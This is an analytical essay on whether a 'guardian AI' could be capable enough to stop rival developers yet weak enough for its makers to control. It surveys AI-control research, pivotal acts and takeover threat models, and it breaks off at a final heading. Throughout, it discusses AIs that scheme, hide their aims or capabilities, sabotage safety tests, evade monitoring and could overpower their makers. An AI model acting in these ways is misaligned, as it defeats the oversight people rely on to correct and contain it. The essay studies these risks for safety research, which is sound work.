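# Whether an AI can be strong enough to stop rivals yet weak enough to control

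## The two conditions a guardian AI would have to meet

A guardian AI is an advanced AI that its makers would use to stop other developers from building a dangerous one. So far it is only a proposal. The idea appeals to people who expect AI to become capable of causing a global catastrophe and who doubt that every developer will hold back voluntarily. Proposals differ on what the guardian would do. In his 2025 essay *AI for AI safety*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works on AI risk, mentions that AIs could help design monitoring mechanisms for computer chips, find ways to shut down a dangerous project by hacking it, or play a part in the armed forces that enforce a ban.

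Whatever method it uses, a guardian AI has to meet two conditions. First, it must be strong enough to stop every rival, meaning any other developer who would otherwise build a dangerous AI. Second, its makers must be able to use it safely, either because it reliably pursues what they intend or because they can control it. Greater ability makes the first condition easier to meet and the second harder, so it is an open question whether any level of ability meets both.

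### Why one developer's caution is not enough

People want a guardian AI because developers advance almost side by side. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, supposed that two years after the leading developer could destroy the world, five others could too. The gaps look smaller now. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models (reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026).

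A developer that builds only harmless systems therefore does not reduce the danger. Yudkowsky's example is a sponge, which is perfectly safe but does nothing to keep a competitor from destroying the world six months later. Slowing down alone has a similar weakness. In the same essay Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that this would delay dangerous abilities by a median of two to three days. His estimate is weak evidence about the effect of a full stop, since Anthropic's research continued during the delay. But Anthropic argued in June 2026, as Quartz (2026) reported, that a full stop by one company would mainly change who leads the field. The company has an obvious interest in that conclusion. Lifland, who wants a pause as soon as possible, nevertheless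 agrees that one country's slowdown would probably not be enough, because making the risk very small would take many years and the American lead over China is much shorter than that.

One option is for rival companies and countries to agree on a common pace. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of the leading AI companies described the pressure on each company and country not to slow down unilaterally, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools a common pace would require. A guardian AI is the alternative for anyone who thinks an agreement will come too late or leave somebody out. Its advocates have often pictured using it for a pivotal act, meaning a single large action that prevents others from building an AI that destroys the world.

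### Four marks on one scale

There are two established ways to make a powerful AI safe to use, alignment and control. Episode 27 of the podcast AXRP (2024) defines alignment as ensuring that AIs don't want to cause harm or take over the world, and AI control as ensuring that they couldn't do so even if they tried. Control has to handle scheming, in which an AI hides its aims and undermines safety measures to gain power later. Countermeasures are everything people do to limit the harm an AI could cause, from monitoring what it writes to improving the security of the computers it might break into.

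Now suppose that a single number could express how able an AI is. Four marks on that scale decide whether a guardian is possible.

- The enforcement threshold is the least ability with which a guardian AI, given the human backing it has, can stop every rival for as long as necessary.
- The danger threshold is the ability at which an AI could cause a global catastrophe if nobody did anything to restrain it.
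- The control limit is the ability beyond which monitoring and containment no longer prevent a catastrophe by an AI that wants one.
- The alignment limit is the highest ability at which developers can make an AI reliably pursue what they intend.

The window is the range of ability above the enforcement threshold and below the control limit or the alignment limit, whichever is higher. The higher limit counts because either control or alignment is enough for safety. Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris argue in Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* (2024) that a scheming AI can cause a catastrophe only if its makers have failed at both. If E is the enforcement threshold, C the control limit and A the alignment limit, the window is empty when E ≥ max(C, A), meaning that every AI strong enough to stop the rivals is also too strong for its makers to control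 and too strong for them to align.

Other writers describe similar conditions, but an AI could meet theirs and still be unable to stop one determined rival. Carlsmith describes a "sweet spot" in which AIs are capable enough to radically improve the world's handling of AI risk but, given the countermeasures, cannot disempower humanity. Greenblatt and Shlegeris ask whether an AI can be "transformatively useful", meaning able to substantially reduce the risk from later AIs, probably by speeding up research and some other tasks by a large factor, perhaps thirty. Evidence that such AIs can be kept under control is therefore relevant to the guardian question only to the extent that their help eventually amounts to enforcement.

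### Safe through weakness, safe through countermeasures

An AI below the danger threshold is passively safe because it is too weak to do great harm, whatever its goals and even if nobody watches it. Between the danger threshold and the control limit, an AI could cause a catastrophe, and only the countermeasures prevent it, so the danger returns if the people in charge grow careless. In MIRI's text, Yudkowsky compares an AI working on a pivotal task to a nuclear core, which melts down unless its operators actively maintain certain properties of the design. He is referring to the AI's own design, but the comparison applies equally well to the countermeasures around it.

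Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sort the arguments a developer might offer for the safety of an AI along much the same lines. The developer can argue that the AI is totally unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures are strong enough, or that the AI is trustworthy despite being able to do harm. These arguments fit an AI below the danger threshold, the control limit and the alignment limit respectively. (For much more powerful systems they add a fourth, deference to credible AI advisors.)

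People often confuse two questions. The first is whether a weak pivotal act exists, meaning a pivotal act that a passively safe AI could perform. This requires the enforcement threshold to lie below the danger threshold. The second is whether a controlled guardian is possible, which requires only that the enforcement threshold lie below the control limit. The control limit is at least as high as the danger threshold, because below the danger threshold there is no catastrophe for countermeasures to prevent, and it may be much higher. A weak pivotal act would therefore show that a controlled guardian is possible, but such a guardian may be possible even if no weak pivotal act exists.

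Yudkowsky's best-known claim on the subject concerns only the weak pivotal act. Nothing that can prevent every other dangerous AI, he writes, is "passively safe in virtue of its weakness". Someone can accept this and still believe there is a window in which an AI is strong enough to stop rivals and can still be controlled. Greenblatt and Shlegeris come close to this position, because they expect the first transformatively useful AIs to be very dangerous without countermeasures but controllable with them. Andrew Critch, another researcher on AI risk, quotes Yudkowsky's claim with approval in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* and looks for a way forward in processes instead of single acts. If a developer shows that its monitoring works, and the monitoring holds up, it has shown that the control limit is higher than Yudkowsky thinks. It has not found a weak pivotal act or refuted his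 claim that there are none.

### An example with invented numbers

In this example, ability runs from 0 to 100, with the danger threshold at 40, the enforcement threshold at 60 and the control limit at 80. We assume for now that developers cannot reliably align anything above 30, so alignment plays no part. No weak pivotal act is possible, because an AI needs an ability of 60 to stop rivals and is already dangerous at 40. But there is a window from 60 to 80 in which an AI is strong enough to stop rivals and developers can still control it.

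An AI at 35 is passively safe but too weak to serve as a guardian. One at 70 can stop rivals while its makers can still control it, and one at 90 can defeat both the rivals and its makers. An AI at 50 could cause a catastrophe if it got loose, so its makers must guard it carefully, even though it cannot yet protect them from rivals. Any developer who wants a guardian has to pass through this intermediate stage.

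Both marks depend on what people do, and different factors move each one. Better countermeasures, such as tighter monitoring and stronger computer security, raise the control limit. If they raise it from 80 to 90, the window grows by half. Carlsmith points out that AIs themselves could help improve the countermeasures. A developer who leaves out half of the monitoring to save time might lower the limit to 55, which would close the window.

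Stronger or better defended rivals raise the enforcement threshold. If they used capable AIs of their own to secure their data centers, the threshold might rise from 60 to 85. The window would then close, even though the guardian and its guards hadn't changed. Time has a similar effect, because the guardian must hold rivals back for as long as necessary, and Yudkowsky expects that weaker groups, with a smaller share of the world's computing power, will increasingly be able to build a dangerous AI. A guardian that could stop five companies this year might not be able to stop fifty in ten years.

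Help from governments lowers the enforcement threshold, since inspectors enforcing a law do work that the AI would otherwise have to do. If the threshold drops to 45, the window is 35 points wide instead of 20. If it drops to 35, it falls below the danger threshold, and a weak pivotal act becomes possible, because a passively safe AI that helps officials find and inspect data centers would be enough. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group to which Lifland belongs, thinks that the US government could already require American companies to pace their development, with almost no preparation. If so, the AI would need hardly any ability to deal with those companies. But such an order would not reach Chinese developers, and the enforcement threshold covers every rival. Yudkowsky's definition of a weak pivotal act also excludes anything people could already do without waiting for AI, so it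 would not apply if governments could stop every rival by themselves, and no guardian would be needed.

The danger threshold depends on what an unrestrained AI could use. Yudkowsky's standard scenario involves firms that turn an emailed DNA sequence into proteins and ship them to the customer. The more such services exist, the less capable an AI must be to cause a catastrophe. If the threshold fell from 40 to 30, the window would still be 60 to 80, and the makers would just have to start guarding their AI sooner.

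The remaining option is alignment. If researchers found a way to align AIs up to 95, the window would run from 60 to 95, but above 80 the AI could overpower its makers, who would be relying on it to choose not to. Carlsmith calls this range the "spicy zone" and considers it much scarier.

### What a single scale leaves out

An AI's ability varies from task to task. A system may be brilliant at finding flaws in software and poor at persuading people, and one of the main disputes is whether an AI can have the useful abilities without the dangerous ones. Carlsmith grants that different uses of AI may have different sweet spots, so that helping countries coordinate, for example, might take less ability than helping with alignment research. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objected in a comment on the essay that treating ability as one-dimensional is "obviously an oversimplification",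 though he accepted it as reasonable for a toy model.

Wentworth's sharper objections concern the marks. How strong an AI a company can safely deploy depends on much besides the AI. He distinguishes what the company could manage if it did everything right by current knowledge from what it could manage with the coordination problems real companies have. He thinks no firm of more than about ten people has ever met the first standard in a new field. In the example, a control limit of 80 under the first standard might be 65 under the second, which would shrink the window from twenty points to five. He adds that every developer has its own limits and that survival depends on all of them. This is a fair criticism of a diagram with one developer in it, but the existence of other developers is also why anyone wants a guardian.

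Wentworth also objects that the lines on such a diagram do not move independently. This is a serious problem for a guardian, because a developer could keep a very strong AI harmless by sealing it off from the world, but it could not then stop rivals. To do its job, the guardian may need permission to break into well-defended computers or to direct machines, and it could misuse each permission. The relevant control limit is therefore the one that holds while the guardian is at work, which may be much lower than the one its developers measured in a laboratory. Carlsmith replied that he had tried more complicated pictures and preferred the simple one. The simple diagram is still useful for stating the disagreement, as long as nobody expects to measure the exact positions of its lines.

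The main positions on guardian AI differ over where the enforcement threshold and the alignment and control limits lie, or over whether a single AI has to reach that threshold. Critch and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whom Carlsmith quotes, think many smaller steps by many people and AIs could hold the danger back, so no single system would have to reach the enforcement threshold. Others hope to raise the alignment limit just enough to align an AI that is strong enough for the task and no stronger. Greenblatt and Shlegeris put their hopes in the control limit, and expect a period in which an untrusted AI can do the most important work under close watch. Yudkowsky thinks no AI will meet both conditions, because an AI able to stop the rivals would also be able to kill everyone, and developers are not on course to learn in time how to prevent that.

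## The case that no such window exists

Yudkowsky makes the best-known case against a guardian AI in seven of the numbered points of MIRI's *AGI Ruin*. He argues that other developers will soon catch up with whoever leads, and that a weak AI, however safe, would not stop them. Stopping them would take an enormous "pivotal act" that people can neither plan nor carry out by themselves, so the AI would have to think of something they could not. An AI able to do that would be too capable for weakness to keep it safe, so Yudkowsky concludes that no pivotal act is within reach of a weak AI.

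His standard of safety is low, since he would accept a guardian with a less than fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people. He also writes that people could probably build an aligned superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. His claim is therefore a forecast about what developers will manage with the methods and time they have, and better methods could prove it wrong.

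### How much power it takes to stop everyone

The premise about rivals still looks right, and because rivals now follow more closely, a guardian's makers have less time than Yudkowsky assumed. He also argued that even if all the powerful developers held back together, they would only postpone the deadline unless hardware and software progress were both severely halted worldwide. He doesn't show that every newcomer would cause a catastrophe, and if the rivals could control or align their own AIs, their catching up would do no harm. But one careless developer is enough to cause a catastrophe, and if control were so easy that even careless developers managed it, nobody would need a guardian.

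That a weak AI leaves the rivals free is close to a truism, at least for a single system working alone. Yudkowsky complains that people keep proposing to use AIs only for some safe-sounding task. Sometimes his answer is that the task takes more dangerous thinking than it appears to. More often it is that the task, even if the AI did it perfectly, would stop nobody. One plan he dismisses on this ground is to improve public debate by letting GPT-4 post scientifically literate arguments on Twitter. (Christiano rejects the assumption that any one act has to do the whole job.)

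Yudkowsky uses "burn all GPUs" as a "mild overestimate" of the ability an AI would need to keep anyone else from destroying the world in the next six months or three years. GPUs are the graphics processing units on which developers train and run AI, and he imagines an AI building molecule-sized machines that spread through the world to find and burn them. He does not advocate this, because the machines would have to work in an extremely complicated open environment, which would make the AI needlessly hard to align. He chose the example because people cannot respectably propose any pivotal act he knows of, and he wanted one he could honestly say he did not support.

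He also uses this yardstick to test clever-sounding alignment proposals, asking how each would help to align a system that could shut down all the GPUs in the world. Many fail, he writes, because the system they describe either can't do anything so powerful or wouldn't be easy to align if it could.

Yudkowsky gives no calculation to support the word "mild". To burn every GPU, an AI would have to reach home gaming computers as well as data centers. If only large clusters of chips can train a dangerous AI, a guardian could ignore home computers, and the enforcement threshold might be much lower than the yardstick suggests. But it would still have to reach every cluster that matters, and sabotage is rarely that complete. The computer worm Stuxnet, by the usual estimate, destroyed about a tenth of Iran's uranium centrifuges.

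The estimate also depends on how long the rivals must stay stopped. Yudkowsky's wording varies between six months and three years. *Launch a nuclear weapon at every semiconductor fab on earth*, an online discussion of what counts as pivotal, illustrates how much this matters with an act that a government could carry out today without any AI. The world might be no better off ten years after its chip factories were destroyed, but someone who had expected AI to kill everyone within six months to two years would have five to twenty times as long to solve alignment. Enforcing a ten-year delay takes less ability than stopping rivals permanently, so anyone who argues that the required ability is near the level needed to build molecular machines has to specify which goal they mean.

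### What people cannot do by themselves

The most important step in Yudkowsky's argument is a dilemma about any proposed act that would stop the rivals and that a harmless AI could perform. If people can already perform the act, they should do so without waiting for the AI. If they can't, it is because the rivals are about as capable as they are and don't want to be stopped. People would then be turning to a system that can do things they could not figure out how to do and were not close to figuring out.

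The two halves of this dilemma leave out tasks that people understand but fail at because they are too slow, too few or too divided. Suppose a treaty limits the size of training runs. Enforcing it means reading the activity logs of every large data center, comparing them with power use and satellite images, and following up each discrepancy. A competent analyst could do this for one data center on one day. Doing it for thousands of data centers every day might take 200,000 analysts, and no agency has that many or could train them in time. Many copies of an AI of ordinary skill could do the work without having any idea that is beyond people.

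Carlsmith, in *AI for AI safety*, lists other jobs of this kind. AIs might negotiate deals between competitors, design ways to make promises credible, or inspect facilities in a way that both sides trust and that protects their secrets. Some of these jobs may require real invention, but much of the work is routine. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) similarly predicts that AI safety will come from many layers of defense rather than one brilliant idea that only an AI scientist could discover. This is only an analogy, because stopping an unwilling rival is a different job from making one's own AI safe. The essay also doesn't argue for a guardian, since it warns against counting on an AI to solve the safety problem for us, partly because it predicts no clear interval between AIs that can do expert research and the wide deployment of powerful ones.

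Yudkowsky could reply that a large number of mediocre AIs is not weak. Two hundred thousand tireless AI analysts with access to every data center's logs would be formidable if they turned on their employers, even if none were cleverer than a person. AIs working in such numbers become dangerous at a lower level of ability than a single copy does, and the fleet may well be above that level. Ordinary skill also helps little when political will is lacking. Better policy memos won't make a reluctant government sign the treaty, and an AI persuasive enough to do so would have one of the abilities that people most fear.

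So the fleet of analysts probably isn't a weak pivotal act, but it weakens the claim that a guardian must be brilliant. This matters for the control limit because people can check an ordinary analyst's work, at least by sampling it, in a way they could never check a design for molecular machines.

Yudkowsky also points out that people in his community have looked for a weak pivotal act and nobody has named one. By his own account this is thin evidence, because if none of the known pivotal acts can be respectably proposed, anyone who had found a weak one would have had good reason to keep quiet.

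Some readers of the essay have offered a shorter argument for the same conclusion. A guardian must be able to get past the defenses of the other leading laboratories. Its makers run a similar laboratory, so it could get past their defenses too. This would be decisive if the makers and the rivals were in the same position, but the makers own the computers the AI runs on. They can read what it writes, limit what it remembers and choose which tools it gets, while a rival sees only an attack from outside. But an AI that works inside the laboratory starts with access that an outside attacker would need weeks to gain, and its makers have probably trained it to break into laboratories like theirs.

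### A reactor that has to work the first time

Yudkowsky compares a working guardian to a nuclear core because its makers would have to run it while it was capable of killing everyone or making itself more dangerous still, and rely on its design to prevent that. The comparison is a good answer to anyone who promises an inherently safe guardian. It doesn't show that a guardian is impossible, since engineers have run nuclear reactors for decades. But those engineers learned partly from accidents, and Yudkowsky thinks the builders of a guardian won't have that chance.

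Yudkowsky's premise is that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try with a dangerous AI. He counts an AI as dangerous if running it unaligned would kill everyone on Earth. One of his examples is an AI that can get onto the internet without permission and build something smarter than itself on the machines it hacks. Developers can learn a great deal from weaker systems, but a sufficiently bad mistake with a dangerous one would leave nobody to learn from it. Yudkowsky attributes practically all of the danger to this, and believes that with unlimited retries people would work out within a hundred years which ideas succeed.

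A further premise concerns training. Developers shape an AI by observing what it does and correcting it, and they can't do this with behavior that kills them. They therefore have to train the AI while it is still passively safe, and the good behavior must then carry over to conditions in which it is dangerous. A guardian's task makes this harder. A developer can put a game-playing AI through millions of cheap practice games, but nobody gets a thousand failed attempts at burning all GPUs, because people would notice. So the skill has to carry over from some other activity, and the good behavior has to carry over along with it. (Yudkowsky also thinks that useful abilities bring dangerous ones with them, as a program that can drive red cars can drive blue ones.)

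Some problems might not appear during safe training. For example, an AI might learn to behave well to deceive its programmers. Yudkowsky guesses that this problem arises about midway through the sequence of alignment problems. If so, about half of them will first appear when the AI can already hide them. The worry doesn't depend on the exact fraction, which rests on his guess.

These premises bear mainly on alignment. He makes two shorter claims against control. The first is that people could not check an AI's world-saving plan before carrying it out, because an AI whose plans they fully understood would be much weaker than they are in that field. The second is that confining an AI works only if it is relatively weak, since the people who operate it are not secure systems. He imagines showing the design of an air conditioner to people in the thirteenth century. They could study every part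 and still not see why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on physics they don't know. A very able AI might similarly exploit facts about human minds that people don't know.

Written out with the four marks, where D is the danger threshold, the complete case consists of three inequalities:

- E > D: no weak pivotal act exists.
- E > A: developers cannot align an AI that is strong enough to stop the rivals.
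- E > C: nor can they control one.

The steps about rivals, weak AIs and the size of the act support only E > D. The other two inequalities need the further premises, and both depend on the same estimate of E. If stopping rivals takes an AI that can design molecular machines, that AI is surely not "relatively weak", and its makers could not check its plans. If a fleet of ordinary analysts would be enough, both claims against control become much weaker, although E > D may still hold. The argument therefore depends more on Yudkowsky's yardstick than its casual introduction suggests.

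Several researchers have become less worried about the first critical try since 2022. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, argues that developers can adapt their safeguards step by step as the models improve. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who quit his job in AI safety because he thinks current strategies will be enough, goes further and argues that people can fail at alignment many times and still be all right, because no new model will give its owner a decisive strategic advantage. He cites the cost of a new model, its relatively slow improvement during training and the smooth progress so far.

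This argument is reassuring about ordinary AIs but not about a guardian, whose purpose is to give its owner a decisive advantage over rivals. If Garriga-Alonso is right, no single new model could do that, and his reason for expecting second chances would not apply to any model that could. Leike also cautions that researchers have so far been working on "easy mode", because the models are not yet really superhuman.

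Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, attacks a different part of the case. He is replying to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. He accepts that getting an AI's motives right on the first safety-critical try is a serious challenge, but disputes that taking over the world would have no downside for the AI. He argues that an AI's wish for power competes with its aversion to certain means and its fear of the consequences of failure. Even a faint wish for power may be enough if there are many easy routes to it, but the same wish may lead to nothing if the routes are few and likely to fail. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares assume that easy routes are plentiful, and he sees no reason to assume this for AIs of middling ability, especially when people restrict what those AIs can do.

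Partial restrictions therefore help somewhat, which is easy to miss in Yudkowsky's comparison with a reactor core on the edge of meltdown. How much they help with a guardian again depends on E. Carlsmith's reply is strongest for an AI slightly above the danger threshold, which could plausibly fail if it rebelled. The reply is weaker for an AI that can overcome every other developer in the world, and weaker still once the AI's makers have given it the tools to do so.

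### Smart enough to help, too dumb to rebel

In October 2025, Joe Rogero made a newer version of the case, about alignment research instead of enforcement, in a post titled *We won't get AIs smart enough to solve alignment but too dumb to rebel*. Rogero is a former reliability engineer who writes and edits for MIRI's communications team. The post belongs to his sequence *Against Muddling Through*, which is aimed mainly at plans that rely on AIs to do most of the alignment work.

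Rogero begins with a thought experiment of Greenblatt's, in which AIs outdo the best human experts in AI research, philosophy and most other research one can do on a computer. He thinks there is about a 60 percent chance that, given the AIs' speed and number, these abilities alone would be enough to take over the world. He is more than 90 percent confident that any AI smart enough to solve alignment for people will also be smart enough to wonder why it should do so.

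Rogero argues that any set of instructions contains conflicts and ambiguities. An AI that asked a human about every one would never get anything done, and an AI that asks only about the important ones must be able to tell which they are. That requires it to be good at understanding and reconciling competing values, so it would probably be good at examining its own. Its work would also consist of thinking, for what might amount to years of subjective time, about what AIs want and what follows from that. If its own aims differed from its makers', Rogero thinks it would be extremely likely to find out.

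Rogero quotes a colleague who doesn't know whether a less able AI could make useful progress without reaching that point. The colleague thinks that even if one could, the right level of ability would be too small a target for developers to hit safely with current tools. Rogero adds that the leading laboratories would go straight past it in pursuit of greater ability. He calls the combination an unstable equilibrium at best and impossible at worst.

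Rogero's argument shows that the AI would have a motive more convincingly than it shows that the AI would have an opportunity. An AI that knows it is misaligned may still be unable to do anything about it, and Rogero explicitly leaves the question of control for later. He also assumes that the AI is misaligned, because he thinks anyone who could build a powerful AI with the right goals wouldn't need its help to solve alignment. Greenblatt replied that AIs just capable enough to take over the research might be much easier to align than wildly superhuman ones.

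The dispute rests on the same question about ideas. *IABIED paradigm confusion and overconfidence*, a critical review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, quotes their online resources on why solving alignment would take a very capable AI. They argue that direct solutions tend to require a much better understanding of intelligence and how to craft it, and that human scientists have made only a little progress on that in seventy years. The reviewer suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares are still thinking within MIRI's picture of the problem, even when they try to address researchers who don't share it. Someone who sees alignment as a long series of engineering tasks will not conclude from seventy years of slow progress that only a genius-level AI could help.

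The step about self-knowledge is weaker when the AI's job is enforcement. An AI that compares power bills with satellite images does not need to study the motives of AIs. A guardian that had to judge which foreign AIs were dangerous might need to, and it would fit its own description of a dangerous AI. Success is also easier to recognize in enforcement. People can see whether a data center has shut down, while a subtly wrong theory of alignment may look just like a correct one. Hidden data centers are the exception, because people can't tell from an empty report whether the inspector found nothing or concealed something.

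Enforcement is worse than research in another respect, because a guardian cannot work from a sealed laboratory and hand over text, as a research AI can. The opportunity that Rogero does not discuss is therefore greater for a guardian. His colleague's remark about the small target applies equally to both. A developer who aims for an ability between 60 and 65 on the invented scale, using tests accurate to within ten points, is as likely to miss with an AI built to inspect chips as with one built to write papers.

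### The general form of the argument

Carlsmith calls the common core of these arguments the "no sweet spot view", which holds that AIs that can radically improve the world's handling of AI risk can already disempower humanity despite the countermeasures. This goes further than the claim that no weak pivotal act exists, because it takes the countermeasures into account. It is also more general than Rogero's thesis, because it applies to any important use of AI, not only to research. For a guardian, it means E ≥ C. A window could then exist only if developers had raised the alignment limit above the enforcement threshold.

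Carlsmith's diagram puts the ability to stop rivals and the ability to disempower people at the same point, though a footnote adds that the ability to disempower people might come first. Suppose that stopping rivals takes an ability of 60. If the control limit is also 60, there is no window, but countermeasures that raised the limit to 65 would open a small one. If the control limit is 40, countermeasures would have to raise it by more than 20 points to open any window. Developers would also have to pass through the range from 40 to 60, where their AI could overthrow them but couldn't yet stop their rivals. A developer with no way to align such an AI would do better not to enter that range.

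Nobody has measured either ability, and Carlsmith does not claim to know which order is right. He says it is not at all clear whether people can benefit from a sweet spot. But he thinks it would be extremely foolish to give up on AI help because of existing objections before seriously trying to use it.

Carlsmith quotes a statement from early 2024 that MIRI's leaders, Yudkowsky and Soares, both think humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability. They think it should enhance human intelligence first and leave alignment to the smarter people who result. Carlsmith expects this to take a long time and probably to require something like a sustained global pause in the meantime. People would have to enforce that pause without a guardian AI, so anyone who recommends the plan must believe that people with enough political will could stop the rivals themselves,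 by methods they already understand. This belief is compatible with the claim that no weak pivotal act exists, because Yudkowsky's definition excludes whatever people can do unaided. It is harder to reconcile with his premise that stopping the rivals takes an AI that can think of what people cannot.

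## The case for using a closely watched AI that nobody trusts

Yudkowsky argues against control by claiming that people could not check a very capable AI's plans or confine it. Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris, who work on AI control at Redwood Research, accept both claims for a sufficiently capable AI, but they disagree with him about the AIs that come earlier. In Redwood's *Thoughts on the conservative assumptions in AI control*, Shlegeris writes that AIs like the ones Yudkowsky describes will eventually exist. But he thinks developers will first build very dangerous and extremely useful AIs that people can still control.

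A developer could use such an AI while assuming that it is an enemy. In 2024 Greenblatt and Shlegeris knew of no way, short of a scientific breakthrough, to be confident that an AI was not scheming except to show that it was too weak to scheme. GPT-4 was weak enough, but an AI strong enough to interest a guardian's makers could not be cleared this way. They would have to treat it as an untrusted model, meaning one that may be working against them.

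### Three properties and their order

Greenblatt and Shlegeris's argument in Redwood Research's 2024 essay depends on the order in which AIs become very dangerous, transformatively useful (for reducing the risk from later AIs) and uncontrollable. An AI is uncontrollable if it is so good at evading countermeasures, or at sabotaging tests of those countermeasures, that controlling it is not feasible. Greenblatt and Shlegeris expect developers to build AIs that are both very dangerous and transformatively useful before any uncontrollable ones.

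An AI becomes very dangerous when its ability reaches the danger threshold D, and uncontrollable when it reaches the control limit C. The claim is that AIs become transformatively useful at a level of ability U that is at least D but below C (D ≤ U < C).

Greenblatt and Shlegeris take their list of useful work from Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI strategy. It includes alignment research, finding and fixing security holes, looking for signs of misaligned AIs, helping an international agency enforce agreements, and giving strategic advice. To speed up all this work enormously, an AI would need broad knowledge, skill at planning, programming and communication, and an understanding of its own situation. They think these abilities are also enough to make it dangerous, because the tasks look about as hard as surviving and spreading as an independent agent that gathers power.

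This inference is strongest for research, which needs nearly all of those abilities at once. A tool that only compares satellite images with power bills needs far fewer, so parts of a guardian could stay below the danger threshold.

In *AI Control with Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, Filan asked why a useful AI would not also be uncontrollable. Shlegeris answered by comparing AI to a huge supply of cheap, fast human labor that may be thoroughly treacherous. Such labor would be transformative but also dangerous, since people have carried out many takeovers in history. Yet Shlegeris thinks that an employer with the powers a developer has over its AIs could make it very hard for these workers to cause a catastrophe. He says the comparison is not a valid argument in itself, but he thinks its main point holds up against the possible objections.

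The essay also describes the AI's disadvantages. The AI may know little about its makers' defenses, has had little practice against them, and may have little time to think before it must act. Its copies would also have to settle on the same plan. Its makers, by contrast, have months, a team and the help of other AIs. Yudkowsky's worry about the first critical try applies here to the AI, which might have to succeed at a takeover on its first attempt because a failure would expose it.

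Greenblatt and Shlegeris admit that this part of their case is hard to justify briefly. Every countermeasure they have considered fails under some conditions, and their optimism comes mostly from having thought through many cases. Readers who have not done the same have to rely largely on their judgment.

### The skills that would break the argument

Proponents of this approach make an exception for any AI that is wildly superhuman at something dangerous. "Wildly" means that a team of people with good tools and months to spend could not understand how the AI's action works, or could not have come up with it themselves. In most fields this would do no harm, as when the Go program AlphaGo played a famous move that no human saw coming. The dangerous skills are hacking, persuasion, and the manipulation of scientific results or conceptual arguments. If an AI were wildly superhuman at one of these,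 people could not tell whether its work was safe, and testers would struggle to estimate what it could do. The countermeasures would probably fail, and the tests meant to reveal that failure might fail too.

Greenblatt and Shlegeris give several reasons to expect useful AIs to arrive without wildly superhuman skill at hacking or persuasion. An AI that was wildly superhuman at everything would have had a weaker predecessor that was already useful. Nothing on Karnofsky's list requires such skill, so developers need not train for it on purpose. They are also unlikely to produce it by accident, because hacking and persuasion tend to improve along with general ability unless the training concentrates on them.

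Training might accidentally make an AI dangerous before it becomes useful. If the only text available for training were chat logs of people trying to extort and manipulate one another, for example, an AI might become superb at extortion first. Filan raised a more realistic worry, that language models sometimes become good at unexpected tasks, such as writing limericks, after ordinary training. Greenblatt ranked this among the top five concerns about the approach, but he had seen few cases of an important ability appearing suddenly and far out of line with the human pattern of skills. Shlegeris added that, to be a problem, the jump would have to be very large and in one of a small set of skills. They based this 2024 forecast on what they called a small number of data points, and later evidence about hacking could most easily prove them wrong.

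The exception matters more for a guardian than for the AI researcher they mainly have in mind. If a guardian has to shut down unwilling rivals by breaking into their computers, its makers will train it to hack, so someone does need to train a dangerous skill on purpose. The guardian might not have to be far better at hacking than humans are. Human hackers do get into well-defended organizations, and thousands of copies of an AI as skilled as a good professional might be enough. But the better the rivals defend themselves, the closer the guardian's ability must come to the level at which control probably fails.

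The essay discusses a similar problem, in which a developer needs an AI with superhuman knowledge of proteins. The developer could train that knowledge into a separate copy and use it only where it has no opportunity to do harm. This would not help much with a guardian, because a specialist in hacking needs access to the systems it is supposed to break into.

### Why ability is easier to test than intent

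Control is easier to test than alignment, an advantage that doesn't depend on these forecasts. An AI may behave well because it has good aims or to convince its makers that it does, and more good behavior doesn't settle which. To test what the AI is able to do, testers look for the most damaging strategy it could follow, train it to carry out the steps, and measure how often it succeeds despite the countermeasures. If it fails even when a capable team does its best to help, it would probably fail on its own.

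Companies that take security seriously think about their staff in much the same way. They cannot make sure that no employee is secretly working for someone else, so they try to limit the harm a few such employees could do.

Greenblatt and Shlegeris point out that the more familiar tests for dangerous abilities, such as whether an AI can copy itself and keep itself running, are a special case in which the developer has no countermeasures. Those tests show whether an AI is below the danger threshold. A guardian's makers would need the fuller test, which accounts for countermeasures and so shows whether the AI is below the control limit.

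The fuller test can go wrong if the AI hides what it can do or if the testers miss its best strategy. So if the tests put the chance of a catastrophe below 1 percent for a scheming AI, Greenblatt and Shlegeris think the real chance is probably more like 5 to 20 percent. They don't derive this range, which is best read as an experienced guess about how often such tests give misleading results.

The overall risk depends on how likely the AI is to be scheming in the first place:

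P(catastrophe from scheming) = P(scheming) × P(catastrophe | scheming)

If the AI has a 10 percent chance of scheming, a 5 to 20 percent risk conditional on scheming becomes an overall risk of 0.5 to 2 percent. If it is certainly scheming, the overall risk is the full 5 to 20 percent. Even a 20 percent risk would meet Yudkowsky's low standard for a guardian. But the estimate is for the first transformatively useful AIs, under the countermeasures the testers examined, so we can't assume it applies to a guardian with permission to disable other people's computers.

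The case also assumes that the developer will do the work of controlling its AI. In 2024 Greenblatt and Shlegeris guessed that control would take about 10 percent of a company's resources by the time AI help had doubled the company's speed. Shlegeris has since become less hopeful that companies will commit those resources. Writing later for Redwood Research, he thought that if AI surpassed human abilities within five years, it was more likely than not that no leading company would follow a plan with clear evidence that its catastrophic risk was below 1 percent a year.

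### Catching the AI in the act

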